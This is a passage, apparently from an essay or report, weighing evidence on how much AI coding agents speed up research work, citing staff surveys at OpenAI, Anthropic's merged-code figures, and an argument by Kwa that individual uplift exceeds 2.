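The evidence on those models is mostly opinions and indirect estimates. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports another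 poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a model from 2024 combined with a mid-career engineer's help.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July, Kwa used this report to argue that individual researchers' uplift was plausibly above 2. Only the trials compared work with AI to similar work without it. They gave the lowest figures, but they also tested the oldest models.
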